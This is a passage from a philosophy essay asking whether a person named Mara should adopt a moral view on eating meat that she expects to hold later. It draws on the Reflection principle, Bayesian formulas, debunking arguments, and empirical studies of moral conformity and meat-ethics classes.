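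Briggs offers the most helpful account of what the losses show. A bookmaker can exploit some people because their opinions contradict one another, which Briggs calls incoherence. A woman who is 70% sure that it will rain tomorrow and 70% sure that it won't would overpay for a pair of bets, one on each outcome, and lose money whatever the weather. The man who expects to go from 0.4 to 0.7 instead has what Briggs calls self-doubt, because he suspects that his later opinions won't fit with his present ones. He may be right to suspect this. Someone who knows that he gambles badly when drunk can predict that he will lose money at the party, and if he makes a mistake, it is getting drunk rather than predicting the loss.

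So the betting argument has little force in Mara's case. At most, it shows that her current views conflict with her later ones, and it gives her no reason to favor the later ones.

### The later self as an expert

Van Fraassen's later defence involves a weather forecaster who announces the chance of rain each evening and updates it overnight for the morning news. One evening he says 50%. Someone who studies his manual discovers that his own procedures will bring the figure below 20% by morning, whatever data arrive overnight. The evening forecast is clearly flawed, even though nobody has bet on it. A listener deciding tonight whether to pack an umbrella wants the best available estimate of what the forecaster will say in the morning, and he isn't giving it.

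He should treat his future self as an expert because by morning he will have all of tonight's data and another night's worth. The essay *Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You* makes the same point with the stock market. When a trader can foresee what everyone will believe about a company next week, she buys or sells now, so today's price already reflects next week's opinion.

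This defence suits moral questions better than the betting argument does, because nobody has to settle a bet. It requires only that the later Mara would be better placed to judge. She might know more about how farms work, for instance, or have noticed that her reasons for sparing dogs apply to pigs. But unlike the forecaster, who knows exactly why his morning self will be better placed, Mara doesn't know exactly why her later self would be. Five more years may not give her better information about what people owe to animals, since she may spend them among friends who all agree with one another.

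### When the principle follows from probability theory

In some circumstances a person doesn't have to decide whether to trust her later self, because the principle follows from having consistent credences. Briggs gives two conditions for this. The person must be certain that she will *conditionalise*, meaning that when she learns something, her new credence in a claim will be the one she already had on the supposition that she would learn it. She must also be certain that whatever she comes to accept as evidence will be true.

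Briggs adds three idealising assumptions. The first is that the person knows her own credences exactly. The second is that she can list in advance the possibilities for what she might learn, and exactly one item on the list will be everything she learns. The third is that she is certain that conditionalising is the right way to change her mind.

Suppose a woman expects to find out next year whether fish feel pain, and she thinks each answer equally likely. Her credence that fishing for fun is wrong is 0.9 on the supposition that they do and 0.3 on the supposition that they don't. Probability theory alone then requires her present credence to be 0.6. If she is also certain that she will learn the right answer and respond to it as she now thinks she should, she can only end up with a credence of 0.9 or 0.3. These assumptions are enough to make her present credence equal the average of her possible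 later ones, as the Reflection principle requires.

Few people can be certain that they will always reason well, so Briggs also gives a formula for those who aren't:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ

Dᵣ is the amount by which she expects a later credence of r to exceed what her evidence at the time will support. When she expects no such error, Dᵣ is zero and the formula is the same as van Fraassen's. When she expects to be overconfident, she subtracts the excess. Briggs adapts an example from Maher about a magician called Persi. You are 90% sure that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, but he is so eloquent that he will convince you completely even if he is only guessing. Suppose you know that you will shortly be certain the coin landed heads. There is a 10% chance that Persi is guessing, and half of his guesses are wrong, so your credence in heads should be 0.95. Dᵣ is therefore 0.05, though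 it would be much larger for an equally eloquent person with poor judgement.

Mara could use the same method on her friends by asking how often people as persuasive as they are turn out to be right. That would let her take account of the effect they will have on her without treating them as authorities. The question is hard to answer in ethics because she has no record of correct answers to check them against, as she might with a magician or a weather forecaster.

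### Drugs, forgetting and bad diets

In the best-known counterexamples to the original principle, your later self knows less than you do now, or reasons worse. David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are sure that you are about to take it, the original principle requires you to be 99% confident already, which you obviously shouldn't be. Under Briggs's formula, you would subtract almost all of that 0.99, because your later confidence will have nothing to do with whether you can fly.

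Memory loss causes a similar problem even when nobody is being irrational. In William Talbott's example, as Briggs retells it, someone eating spaghetti knows that she will eventually forget this dinner. She will remember only that she has spaghetti about one night in ten, so her later credence that she had it tonight will be 0.1. That credence will be reasonable then, but it gives her no reason now to doubt that she is eating spaghetti. People can lose moral insight in the same way. A man who worked in a slaughterhouse in his twenties may care less about it at 50 because he no longer remembers the place clearly, even though he has found no argument against his old concern.

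Van Fraassen was unwilling to restrict the principle for such cases. He imagines a team of scientists who discover that belief in materialism, the view that everything is physical, results from a dietary deficiency. A non-materialist member of the team learns that her diet will have that deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks she should say that, now that she knows the danger, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons. If the deficiency would prevent this, whatever she says in five years won't count as her opinion, so the principle won't apply to it.

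The second half of that reply is unconvincing in milder cases. A man who has drunk two bottles of wine and insists that he can drive home surely believes it, and van Fraassen concedes that there is no sharp line between the cases. It seems simpler to admit that the man has an opinion and that his sober self should ignore it. But the first half is useful to anyone in Mara's position, since a person who learns that something irrelevant is likely to change her mind can watch for its influence and may be able to stop it.

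### Values as beliefs about value

So far the argument has concerned credences. Mara might instead come to care more about animals without changing any belief, and it is less clear that the Reflection principle applies to that kind of change. Pettigrew discusses a theory on which the principle always applies to changes in values. According to this theory, some things are objectively more valuable than others, and how much a person values something is her best estimate of its objective value. A change in her values is therefore a change in her beliefs about a matter of fact.

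In Pettigrew's example, Effie is 20 and deciding whether to join the army. She has a credence of 0.5 that a soldier's life has an objective value of 9, and a credence of 0.5 that it has a value of 1. Civilian life has a value of 5 either way. Soldiering therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 for her, so she is indifferent between the two. But she has seen that people form strong views about the army by the age of 30. She expects that by then her credence that a soldier's life has a value of 9 will be either 0.9 or 0.1, and she thinks these are equally likely whether or not she enlists.

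| | Soldier | Civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Effie at 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, if she comes to admire soldiering | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 |
| Effie at 30, if she comes to disapprove of it | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 | 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 |
| Average of her two later estimates | 5 | 5 |

Pettigrew's 2018 draft gives the later values of civilian life as 1.8 and 8.2, but these must be slips, since he describes it as worth 5 whichever possibility is true. The correction doesn't affect his conclusion. For both careers, the average of Effie's later estimates equals her present estimate, so it makes no difference whether she decides by her present values or by the average of her future ones. Pettigrew proves that this holds for anyone who obeys the Reflection principle and thinks that what is objectively valuable has no bearing on what will happen.

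Although the averages agree, Effie would still gain from knowing what her later self thinks. If she could wait until she was 30 to decide, she would enlist if soldiering then seemed worth 8.2 and otherwise remain a civilian, which is worth 5. By her present estimate, the chance to wait is worth the average of the two, 6.6, compared with 5 for deciding today. This assumes that her later opinion will be better informed, and not just stronger.

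Unlike Effie, Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters, knows how his values will change. His pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires, and if he accepts, he can't change his mind. He would like to accept, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Suppose his credence that charity is the better use of the money is 0.8, and he is sure it will be 0.2 when he retires. The Reflection principle requires him to lower it to 0.2 now and refuse the offer.

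Pettigrew thinks most people would see Fernando's later opinion as more like the drugged man's than the morning forecaster's. To allow for this, he considers the Weak Reflection Principle, which requires a person's present credences to match the average of her later ones only if she knows that the later ones will be rational and that she will reach them from her present ones by a rational process. If Fernando's concern for the poor will simply fade, the principle does not apply, and he should decide by his present credences and accept the offer.

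But Pettigrew's description of Fernando doesn't settle whether the change would be irrational. Fernando might move to a suburb where nobody mentions global poverty, which would give him good reason to ignore his later opinion. He probably wouldn't have good reason to ignore it if he discovered that one of his children can't work because of an illness, or realised that he had always underestimated what parents owe their children. Calling the change irrational is also convenient for Fernando, since it lets him keep his present opinion. Hanson made much the same complaint about Fogel. To use the weakened principle honestly, a person has to find out what would cause the change before deciding whether it would be rational.

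The theory that values are beliefs about objective value also requires a correct answer to every question about what is better than what, and by how much, including whether self-direction is better than conformity. Pettigrew rejects it for this reason and would rather give some weight to both present and future values. Mara needs to assume much less than the theory does. She can think there is a truth about whether it is wrong to hurt pigs for bacon without thinking there is a correct score for every career.

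### The argument by elimination

These principles support a more general argument about foreseeable shifts. Suppose Mara can already see the considerations that will persuade her. If the suffering of pigs will be a good reason to condemn bacon in five years, it is a good reason now. *Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You* calls such considerations "equally moving" in the present. So they should move her now. Once they have moved her as far as they should, she can expect no further shift from them.

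She can't explain the rest of the shift by saying she will learn something new. If she has no idea whether the next five years of research will make animals seem more capable of suffering or less, she can't predict which way it will move her. If she expects the research to count against eating them on balance, that expectation is already a reason to think worse of eating them today. So if she has taken all this into account and still foresees a shift, she needs another explanation.

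One possibility is that Mara is making a mistake now. She knows the relevant facts but isn't giving them the weight she would if she had nothing to lose. Somin suspected something like this of himself. If Mara finds this is true of her, she should change her view today, because waiting would only postpone the correction.

Another explanation is that the later process won't track reasons, so it would lead her to condemn meat-eating whether or not there was a good case against it. For example, she might want to please her friends, or forget what she now knows. Her forecast would then be no evidence that eating meat is wrong, and she should keep her present view.

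The later Mara may also be able to do something she can't do yet, such as follow a long argument about moral status or recognise distress in an animal that doesn't cry out. The considerations are already there, but she can't see them yet, so she can hardly blame herself for not responding to them. She might try to acquire the ability sooner.

These explanations correspond roughly to the ways a person can fail to meet the conditions of Briggs's result. Someone who makes a mistake now has credences that don't fit together. Someone whose later process won't track reasons can't be certain that she will conditionalise on true evidence. The formal theory leaves out missing abilities because it requires people to be certain of every necessary truth, even those they haven't worked out, and to be able to list in advance everything they might learn.

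More than one explanation can be correct, so Mara can't dismiss the whole forecast just because her friends are responsible for part of it. If she expects to reach a credence of 0.9 for good reasons in some share of possible futures, her present credence must be at least 0.9 times that share. With a present credence of 0.2, the share can be at most 22%. On her original forecast of 80%, she would therefore have to think that at least 58 of the 80 percentage points came from pressure, forgetting or something else unrelated to the merits of the case. On the forecast of 34%, she would have to think this of only about 12 points, which is much easier to believe. Someone who is only modestly confident that she will change her mind can often keep her present view without inconsistency, but someone who is very confident can do so only if she thinks the change would mostly come from something other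 than good reasons.

### Arguments not yet worked through

The weakest step in this reasoning is the claim that considerations Mara can foresee should move her now. She might know that an argument will persuade her without having worked through it. A mathematics student is in this position when her lecturer tells her that everyone who has checked a certain proof accepts it. She should be confident that the theorem is true before she reads the proof, but she doesn't yet know why it is true, and she couldn't say whether it would still hold if someone changed one of its assumptions. Similarly, if Mara adopted her later self's confidence that eating meat is wrong because she expects an argument to convince her, she would lack the understanding to say whether it is wrong to eat oysters, or eggs from a neighbour's hens.

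The student also has better grounds for confidence than Mara. Mathematicians who check a bad proof usually find the flaw, so their agreement is strong evidence. Moral arguments convince some careful people and not others, so Mara's expectation of being convinced is some evidence that the argument is good, but much weaker than the student's.

Luc Bovens raised the question of whether people should change their views before they see the evidence they expect, using an example that Briggs discusses. A scientist at a small-town university thinks she has strong evidence for an exciting new hypothesis. She also knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that they are right to do so. Briggs thinks she should become less confident now, provided she is sure that the coming evidence will be true and not misleading and that she will respond to it properly.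 One can object that she should wait, because expecting evidence against a hypothesis is not the same as having it. But Briggs's answer seems right, because the failure rate of similar discoveries is itself evidence about this one, and the scientist already has it. In the same way, if Mara knew that most people who studied the question carefully ended up condemning meat-eating, she should be more inclined to condemn it now. But she knows only that people with friends like hers often end up condemning it, which is less useful evidence.

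Mara also has to avoid circular reasoning. A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that a person could start believing any nonsense today just because she predicts she will believe it tomorrow. If Mara adopts a view because she forecasts it, and the forecast comes true because she adopted the view, then facts about animals have played no part. She should forecast what she would come to think if she didn't act on the forecast.

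Another reader of the essay jokingly complained that he wanted to become a future self who knows everything but couldn't simply update to match it. This is a real limit, because a person can adopt a conclusion in advance only if she can already tell what it will be.

### Experience that cannot come early

Thinking about an experience can't always replace having it. Pettigrew notes that new parents often say that holding their baby for the first time taught them the importance of family. Many of them had heard a lot about parenthood beforehand. If they did learn something from the experience, no amount of earlier reasoning could have taught it to them. Someone who has never had a child may not be able to describe what she would learn, so she couldn't include it in the list of possible evidence that Briggs's result requires.

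But the parents' choice of words doesn't show that they learned anything about value. People become attached to their children, and an attached parent would probably say that the experience had taught her something whether or not it had. The same doubt would arise if Mara expected a day at a pig farm to change her mind. This evening she could look up some of what she would learn there, such as how much room each pig has, and those facts should affect her view right away. The rest of the change might come from a better grasp of what the animals go through, or only from disgust. Disgust alone wouldn't show that her new view was right, just as fainting at the sight of an operation doesn't show that surgery is wrong.

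The argument by elimination also leaves out the possibility that both the earlier and the later view are reasonable. Pettigrew thinks even the weakened principle fails for this reason, since a man called Franklin might reasonably expect to go from favouring health charities to favouring educational ones. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman rejects Reflection for Desires, the parallel rule about preferences.

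Even where only one view is reasonable, a confident forecast may be compatible with several explanations. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is thinking of enrolling at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief (roughly, they think people can choose what to believe). She is 90% sure that she would come out believing in God. She might think the university would ruin her standards of evidence, in which case she has no reason to become more confident that God exists. She might think it would teach her to notice a subtle kind of evidence she has been missing, in which case she should take her later belief seriously now. Or she might think it would teach her to notice this evidence but also to give it slightly too much weight, in which case she should move part of the way towards her later belief now. Her 90% forecast is the same in all three cases, so to choose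 between them she would have to find out how the university changes its students' minds.

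## Checking whether the change would come from social pressure

Mara's friends gave up meat before she had any doubts about eating it, so they may well cause the change she foresees. If she would end up agreeing with them whatever the merits of their view, the argument by elimination implies that her forecast gives her no reason to change her view now. But friends can also influence only what she says, or they may give her good reasons to change her mind.

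### How friends could produce the change

Mara might come to say that eating meat is wrong without believing it. The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), calls this *preference falsification*, which means misrepresenting what you want or think because of how others would react. On his account, people deciding what to say in public consider what their words will achieve, how others will treat them, and how much it would bother them to hide their views. What Mara says at dinner will have little effect on how pigs are treated, but disagreeing could spoil the evening, so she may find it easier to agree.

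Her friends may be doing the same. Suppose one of five friends is convinced and says so. Another has no strong opinion but will agree once one person has spoken, a third once two have, a fourth once three have, and the last once four have. Soon all five condemn meat, though only one has a firm view. If the second friend had waited for two people to speak, the convinced friend would have been the only one condemning it. Mara can't tell from the conversation whether all five reached this view on their own or four of them went along with the first.

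Mara's own opinion could also stay the same while her sense of what other people accept changes. She might notice that more people disapprove of eating meat, and stop serving it to guests. If she pictures herself in five years among people who all disapprove, she may mistake a prediction of their views for a prediction of her own.

A new job or circle of friends can give a person a motive to reason badly. *More On Future Self Paternalism*, a reply to Hanson's remarks about Fogel, describes how this might happen to a young liberal who goes into business. His employer expects him to act as if he cared about making money, and he can't easily stop thinking that way when he goes home. Some of his colleagues never shared his politics, and the others don't want him to remind them of what they gave up. He also has less time to study and reflect.

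At the moment Mara has a motive to think that eating meat is acceptable, because she likes it. *Understanding the Process of Moralization* (Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues, 2019) suggests that people who would have to give up a pleasure look for ways not to see it as a moral issue, for example by persuading themselves that animals don't really suffer. If Mara took a job at an animal charity, she would have a motive to believe that animals do suffer.

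Someone can also come to sincerely hold a view she first adopted under social pressure, a process called *internalisation*. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Mechanics of Moral Change* (2020), describes the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's theory that conscience began with rules people followed to avoid punishment. Eventually they stopped thinking about the punishment and simply felt that they ought to follow the rules. Boehm is explaining how humans evolved, but something similar could happen to Mara if she gave up meat to please her friends and gradually came to care about the animals. Her concern would then be sincere, and she might not remember that the pressure came first.

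### Group pressure in experiments

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report that Asch's 123 participants gave wrong answers in 36.8% of these trials, and that the average in 44 close replications was 25%. Psychologists have since run similar experiments with moral questions, where participants can't check the answer by looking.

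Payel Kundu and Denise Cummins (2013) asked students to judge moral dilemmas either alone or in a group of actors. The actors made students more willing to accept acts that people usually reject, and less willing to accept acts that people usually think are fine. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes the effect as strong, but the experiment had only 33 participants.

Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023), in *Online Moral Conformity*, ran a larger test with 120 adults on video calls. Half answered alone, and half answered after four actors posing as participants. On eight of the dilemmas, the actors all gave the answer that most people had rejected in earlier studies. For example, nobody who answered alone said a doctor should kill a healthy man to give his organs to five patients, but 15% of those who had just heard four people approve of it did. On all eight,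 people who heard the actors were more likely to give the actors' answer, by an average of about 14 percentage points, but only four of the differences were statistically significant. The researchers didn't ask for private opinions, so they couldn't tell whether the 15% had changed their minds or just didn't want to contradict four strangers.

*Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024) reports how often students changed their moral judgments when a group disagreed with them. At home, 103 students at a Polish university read 20 short descriptions of people, such as a woman who spanks her child with a spatula for getting bad grades, and privately judged whether each was mainly a good or a bad person. About two weeks later, they judged the same people again in a room with three actors, who always gave the opposite of the student's first answer. The students switched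 to the actors' answer 43% of the time. When 138 British students did the same in virtual reality with three avatars, they switched 28% of the time.

The 43% probably exaggerates the effect of the group, because some students would have changed their answers anyway. The researchers chose descriptions of fairly ambiguous behaviour, and they had no control group. Rehren found that 14% of people switched sides on a moral dilemma in about a week without any pressure. If the Polish students were equally changeable, the group would account for about 29 of the 43 points. The researchers also didn't ask the students for their private opinions again, so much of the effect could have been preference falsification.

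People may also follow a group because they think it knows something they don't. Bocian and Paruzel-Czachura each mention this possibility, which is more plausible when people are judging an ambiguous moral case than when they are judging the length of a line. Someone who follows a group for this reason may sincerely change her mind, and may be right to do so.

Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012), in *Conformorality. A Study on Group Conditioning of Normative Judgment*, found that people conformed on moral questions especially when social presence was high. Mara might therefore be more easily swayed by people she is with at dinner than by an article a friend sends her. Her independent character may not protect her. Fedorov (2025) found that 34% of participants conformed markedly in at least one direction, and that conformity was unrelated to the traits he measured.

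All of these experiments were short and used strangers. Mara's friends have years to influence her, and she cares much more about what they think, so the pressure on her could be greater. They also have time to explain their views, which the actors never did.

### The same-sex marriage ruling

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people five times in the months around the ruling. After the ruling, people saw other Americans as more supportive of gay marriage than before, but their own support did not change. They found the same pattern in separate data that compared different people before and after the ruling. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, the pattern held for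 both liberals and conservatives.

Tankard and Paluck had also run an experiment before the ruling, described in Princeton SPIA's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017). Some participants read that the Court would probably rule in favour of gay marriage, and others read the opposite. Those who expected a favourable ruling gave higher estimates of public support, and in this case their own attitudes were more favourable too. They may have been reacting briefly to what they had just read. It is also possible that an announcement can change some people's views, but that the real ruling didn't because people heard so much else about the issue at the same time.

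The survey covered about five months, which may be too short for internalisation. The McGill Reporter article *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* describes another study, which found that anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that had passed their own laws allowing same-sex marriage. This might mean that laws gradually change private attitudes, but states may also pass such laws because attitudes there are already changing.

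Mara can use the distinction between norms and attitudes when she records her own view. Next to her confidence that eating meat is wrong, she could write down what share of the people she knows think so. If only that share rises over time, she is noticing a change in other people.

### Classes on the ethics of eating meat

The actors in the conformity experiments gave no reasons. In a philosophy class, students hear an argument and can object to it, so a class might show how much reasons alone can change people's minds about eating meat.

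For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 students at a Californian university into two groups. One group read an essay by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could choose to watch a short film about factory farming. The other group read and discussed an essay by Singer on giving to charity. Singer, who is well known for defending vegetarianism, and Cokelet expected the first group to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because he had found that philosophy professors are more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat but report eating about as much of it.

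About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers also had campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

However, all the instructors who taught the classes on meat were vegetarians, and some told their students so. The share of students who agreed that factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% to 59% depending on the instructor. Rachels's argument may have persuaded some students, and others may have wanted to be like an instructor they admired.

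*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports on 730 students who read and discussed an essay by Rachels. About half also saw a film. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no detectable difference between students who saw the film and those who didn't. Among the 113 students whose purchases the researchers could trace, meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases, while it hardly changed in a comparison group who took none of the courses. Most of the instructors were not vegetarians, and the fall in meat purchases was similar whether or not the instructor was one. Even students whose instructors disclosed that they ate meat became more critical of eating it.

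So the effect doesn't depend on having a vegetarian instructor or seeing upsetting footage, but there were still signs of social influence. Students were more critical of meat if their instructor said they were vegetarian than if their instructor said they ate meat. At the end of the class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and between 5% and 79% of each class did. One instructor reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

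These studies do not separate the effect of the argument from that of classroom pressure, because every student who studied meat read an essay arguing one side and then discussed it with classmates. Researchers could separate the two by giving some students the essay to read alone and telling others only that their classmates had turned against eating meat.

The charity classes had much the same format, but students who read Singer's essay were no more likely to condemn spending on luxuries than students who had studied meat, and they were less inclined to avoid such spending themselves. A one-sided essay and a discussion are evidently not enough to make students agree, which makes it more likely that the content of Rachels's argument mattered. However, students may also have felt more pressure about meat than about luxuries.

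The results give a rough idea of how often an argument might change the mind of someone like Mara. In the first study, 71% of the charity group did not agree that factory-farmed meat is unethical, and the groups differed by 14 points, so the class seems to have won over about a fifth of the students who would otherwise not have agreed. In the follow-up, which had no comparison group for opinions, agreement rose by 17 points, or about a quarter of the 63% who had not agreed at first. Many of the students who came to agree may have done so only slightly, and the researchers asked them soon after the class. Still, given Mara's 34% forecast from the base rates, it's plausible that good reasons would account for much of the change.

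### Testing for pressure

Mara can't observe her later self, but she can test the doubts she already has and ask people who changed their minds before her.

She can start by asking whether she would hold the view in private. If she is travelling alone and still thinks eating the sausage would be wrong, even though her friends will never know, then she isn't just pretending to hold the view. This test can work well when people are only trying to fit in. *The influence of observers on children’s conformity in moral judgment behavior* reports an experiment in which 7 of 15 children conformed at least once when the others could hear their answers, compared with 2 of 15 when the others couldn't.

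The test misses internalised pressure, since a person may feel guilty when alone only because her friends taught her to. It can also wrongly suggest social pressure if Mara looks at what she eats instead of what she thinks. In the follow-up study, 20% of purchases by students who agreed that factory-farmed meat is unethical contained meat, compared with 26% of purchases by the other students.

Another test is whether Mara would still hold the view after leaving the group. If she held it only because of social pressure, she would drop it. She could ask former members what they think now, which is better evidence than her own guess.

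But people also lose good views when they leave the people who reminded them of the reasons. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study by Andrew Jalil and others in which economics students bought less meat after a class on its effects on the climate and health, then slowly returned to their old habits by the end of the academic year, even though the facts about the climate hadn't changed. A person can also keep a view after leaving a group simply because she has internalised it or made it part of how she sees herself.

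Mara can also ask whether a group with the opposite view would have moved her just as easily. If she had spent the same years with friends who hunted, enjoyed barbecues and made fun of vegetarians, would she now be equally sure that eating meat is fine? If so, she may simply be absorbing her friends' opinions. In Kundu and Cummins's experiment and in the one on video calls, the actors moved people in either direction, so at least some people are open to this kind of influence.

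This test is hard to do by imagination alone, because most people think they would have recognized that the other group was wrong. Mara could spend some time with her meat-eating brother and his friends and notice how her confidence changes. Failing the test doesn't always mean a belief is unreliable. A patient who believes her doctor about a rash would have believed the opposite if the doctor had said so, but her belief is still a good one if the doctor examined the rash carefully. Mara should therefore consider whether the group's opinion depends on good reasons, as well as whether hers depends on the group.

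Finally, she can try to name the reason for her change. Feinberg and colleagues followed people through a university course and two shorter courses about eating meat. They found that people came to see meat as a moral issue mainly by connecting it with a principle they already held or by feeling moral emotions such as disgust or guilt. If Mara can say that she has always thought it wrong to hurt animals for fun, and that taste is a similar sort of pleasure, she has a reason she can examine.

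The choice-blindness experiment shows the weakness of this test, since people argued fluently for positions they had just rejected. A more demanding test is whether Mara follows her reason when it conflicts with her friends' views. If suffering is what matters, she should probably worry about eggs from caged hens, even if her friends eat them, and worry less about mussels, even if her friends avoid them. If she sides with her friends in every such conflict, the reason probably has little influence on her opinions. But some people recognise that an act is cruel long before they can explain why, so being unable to name a reason doesn't prove that there isn't one.

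### Whether a social cause discredits a view

If the tests suggest that Mara's friends would be largely responsible for her later view, it may seem obvious that she should ignore it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a similar worry about his own belief in a distinction between statements that are true because of what they mean and statements that are true because of how the world is. He noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford, as he had, generally accepted this distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard generally didn't. He would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard, and going to Oxford was not evidence that it was correct.

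A *debunking argument* uses the cause of a belief to undermine it. In Mara's case, the argument would be that she will condemn eating meat because of who her friends are, which has nothing to do with whether eating meat is wrong. Her later belief would therefore give her no reason to think it is wrong. Even if this argument works, it only removes a reason for her to change her mind and doesn't show that eating meat is acceptable.

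Neither Roger White nor Katia Vavova thinks that an irrelevant cause is enough by itself to discredit a belief. In *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), White doubts that learning where a belief came from does much to undermine it. Often the challenge comes from something else, such as discovering that equally capable people disagree. In *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), Vavova argues that a person should lose confidence to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken, where "independent" means that she can't use the belief in question to defend itself. Someone who learned about evolution only because rain drove her into a museum has no reason to doubt it, even though the rain has no bearing on whether evolution is true, but someone who learned about it from a man who makes things up does have a reason.

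On Vavova's standard, Mara needs some reason to think that her friends' influence would lead her astray. She might have one if they make fun of anyone who disagrees, or if they would have been just as persuasive about a bad cause. Her credence of 0.2 that eating meat is wrong means odds of 1 to 4. If her friends would be equally likely to convince her whether or not it is wrong, knowing that they will convince her leaves the odds unchanged. If they would be three times as likely to convince her if it is wrong than if it isn't, the odds become 3 to 4, a credence of about 0.43.

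Mara has to use some of her moral beliefs to estimate that ratio. If she set them all aside, she couldn't tell whether anyone's influence leads towards the moral truth, and she would have to doubt even that torture is wrong. Vavova has objected similarly to attempts to debunk all of morality by explaining how it evolved. It seems more reasonable for Mara to set aside her opinion about meat and rely on beliefs she is surer of, such as that cruelty is bad and that people who never listen to objections are poor judges.

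Her friends' agreement may itself be evidence. Suppose each of the five would be 60% likely to condemn eating meat if it is wrong and 40% likely if it isn't. If they formed their opinions independently, their agreement would multiply her odds by about 7.6 (1.5 for each friend, multiplied together) and raise her credence from 0.2 to about 0.65. If four of them were copying the fifth, it would multiply her odds by only 1.5 and raise her credence to about 0.27. To find out how independent their opinions are, she would need to ask each friend privately how they came to their view. She would also have to count the people who disagree, including her brother and most of the other people she knows, although their views may be weaker evidence because many of them may never have thought about it and most of them like meat.

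Pressure can also make a person look at good reasons she would otherwise have ignored. If Mara reads about pig farming only because her friends keep mentioning it, what she learns is no less true. The danger is that her friends will choose what she reads. She could reduce that danger by asking someone who disagrees with them to recommend the best defence of eating meat.

The debunking argument also applies to the view she holds now. She grew up among people who ate meat and has always enjoyed it, and Feinberg and colleagues treat both conformity and pleasure as obstacles to seeing eating meat as a moral issue. If social causes were enough to discredit her later view, they would discredit her present one too. If she concludes that neither view deserves the confidence she would have in it, she shouldn't automatically keep her credence at 0.2.

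People who changed their minds against the pressure around them are more informative. A cattle farmer who gives up meat, and loses friends and income as a result, probably didn't do it to fit in. The same is probably true of a vegetarian who lives with other vegetarians and comes to think eating meat is acceptable. Such people can still be wrong, and some people enjoy disagreeing. But if Mara asks several people of both kinds what persuaded them, she can consider their reasons without wondering whether they were only trying to please their friends.

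## Checking whether the change would come from a skill not yet learned

Some of the people Mara asks may tell her that no argument persuaded them. They learned to make a few good dinners without meat, or got used to turning down their mother's roast, and later noticed that eating animals had come to seem wrong. One explanation considered in the argument by elimination was that Mara will later be able to do something she can't do yet. If that explains her forecast, she can try to learn the skill now, without first deciding whether her later view is correct.

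### Cooking, self-command and noticing

Learning to cook without meat is the simplest case. In the toy model, it changed what Mara ate but not how much she cared about animals, and she could still think there is nothing wrong with eating bacon.

Mara may also lack self-command, the ability to do what she thinks best while feeling something unpleasant. When she thinks about pigs at breakfast, she feels guilty, so she stops thinking about them. When she asks for a meatless meal at her brother's house, he sighs, so she eats the chicken. If she learned to put up with the sighing, she could act on the concern she already has. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Agnes Callard, 2017) describes overcoming weakness of will as coming to behave as one's values have always required.

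However, learning to bear guilt could move Mara's moral view in either direction. If she can tolerate the guilt long enough to ask whether she has done anything wrong, she will probably think more clearly about meat. But she might only learn to enjoy bacon despite the guilt, which would make her better at ignoring a feeling that may have been right.

Philosophers disagree most about moral perception. Mara might learn to notice suffering she now overlooks, such as the distress of a sow who bites the bars of her crate all day. Part of this skill is ordinary knowledge of animals, which someone can have without being troubled by what happens to pigs. A vet who eats pork can spot a lame pig across a yard as well as a vet who doesn't. But people who say they have learned to see what is wrong with a farm usually mean more than this knowledge. The sow's distress now strikes them as a reason to act,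 and it's hard to say whether they have become better at noticing something they always cared about or have begun to care.

*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) discusses an example from the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter is committed to opposing sexism and racism, but he recognises only the blatant cases. When women he knows call a man sexist, he often can't see why, even after they explain. If Peter learned to recognise the subtler cases, his values would stay the same, because he already cared about sexism. Mara resembles Peter if she objects to cruelty whenever she recognises it but has not recognised it on farms. If she could watch the sow, understand what the animal was going through and still not mind, she would have to start caring before her view changed, because better perception would not be enough.

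### Virtue as a skill

Aristotle compared learning to be just with learning to build, since people learn both by doing them. Julia Annas develops the comparison in *Intelligent Virtue*, where she says that virtues and practical skills both involve a need to learn from people who already have them and what she calls the drive to aspire. A good apprentice tries to understand why the builder works as he does instead of just copying him. She makes the skill her own and keeps improving, so that she can handle a house unlike any she has worked on.

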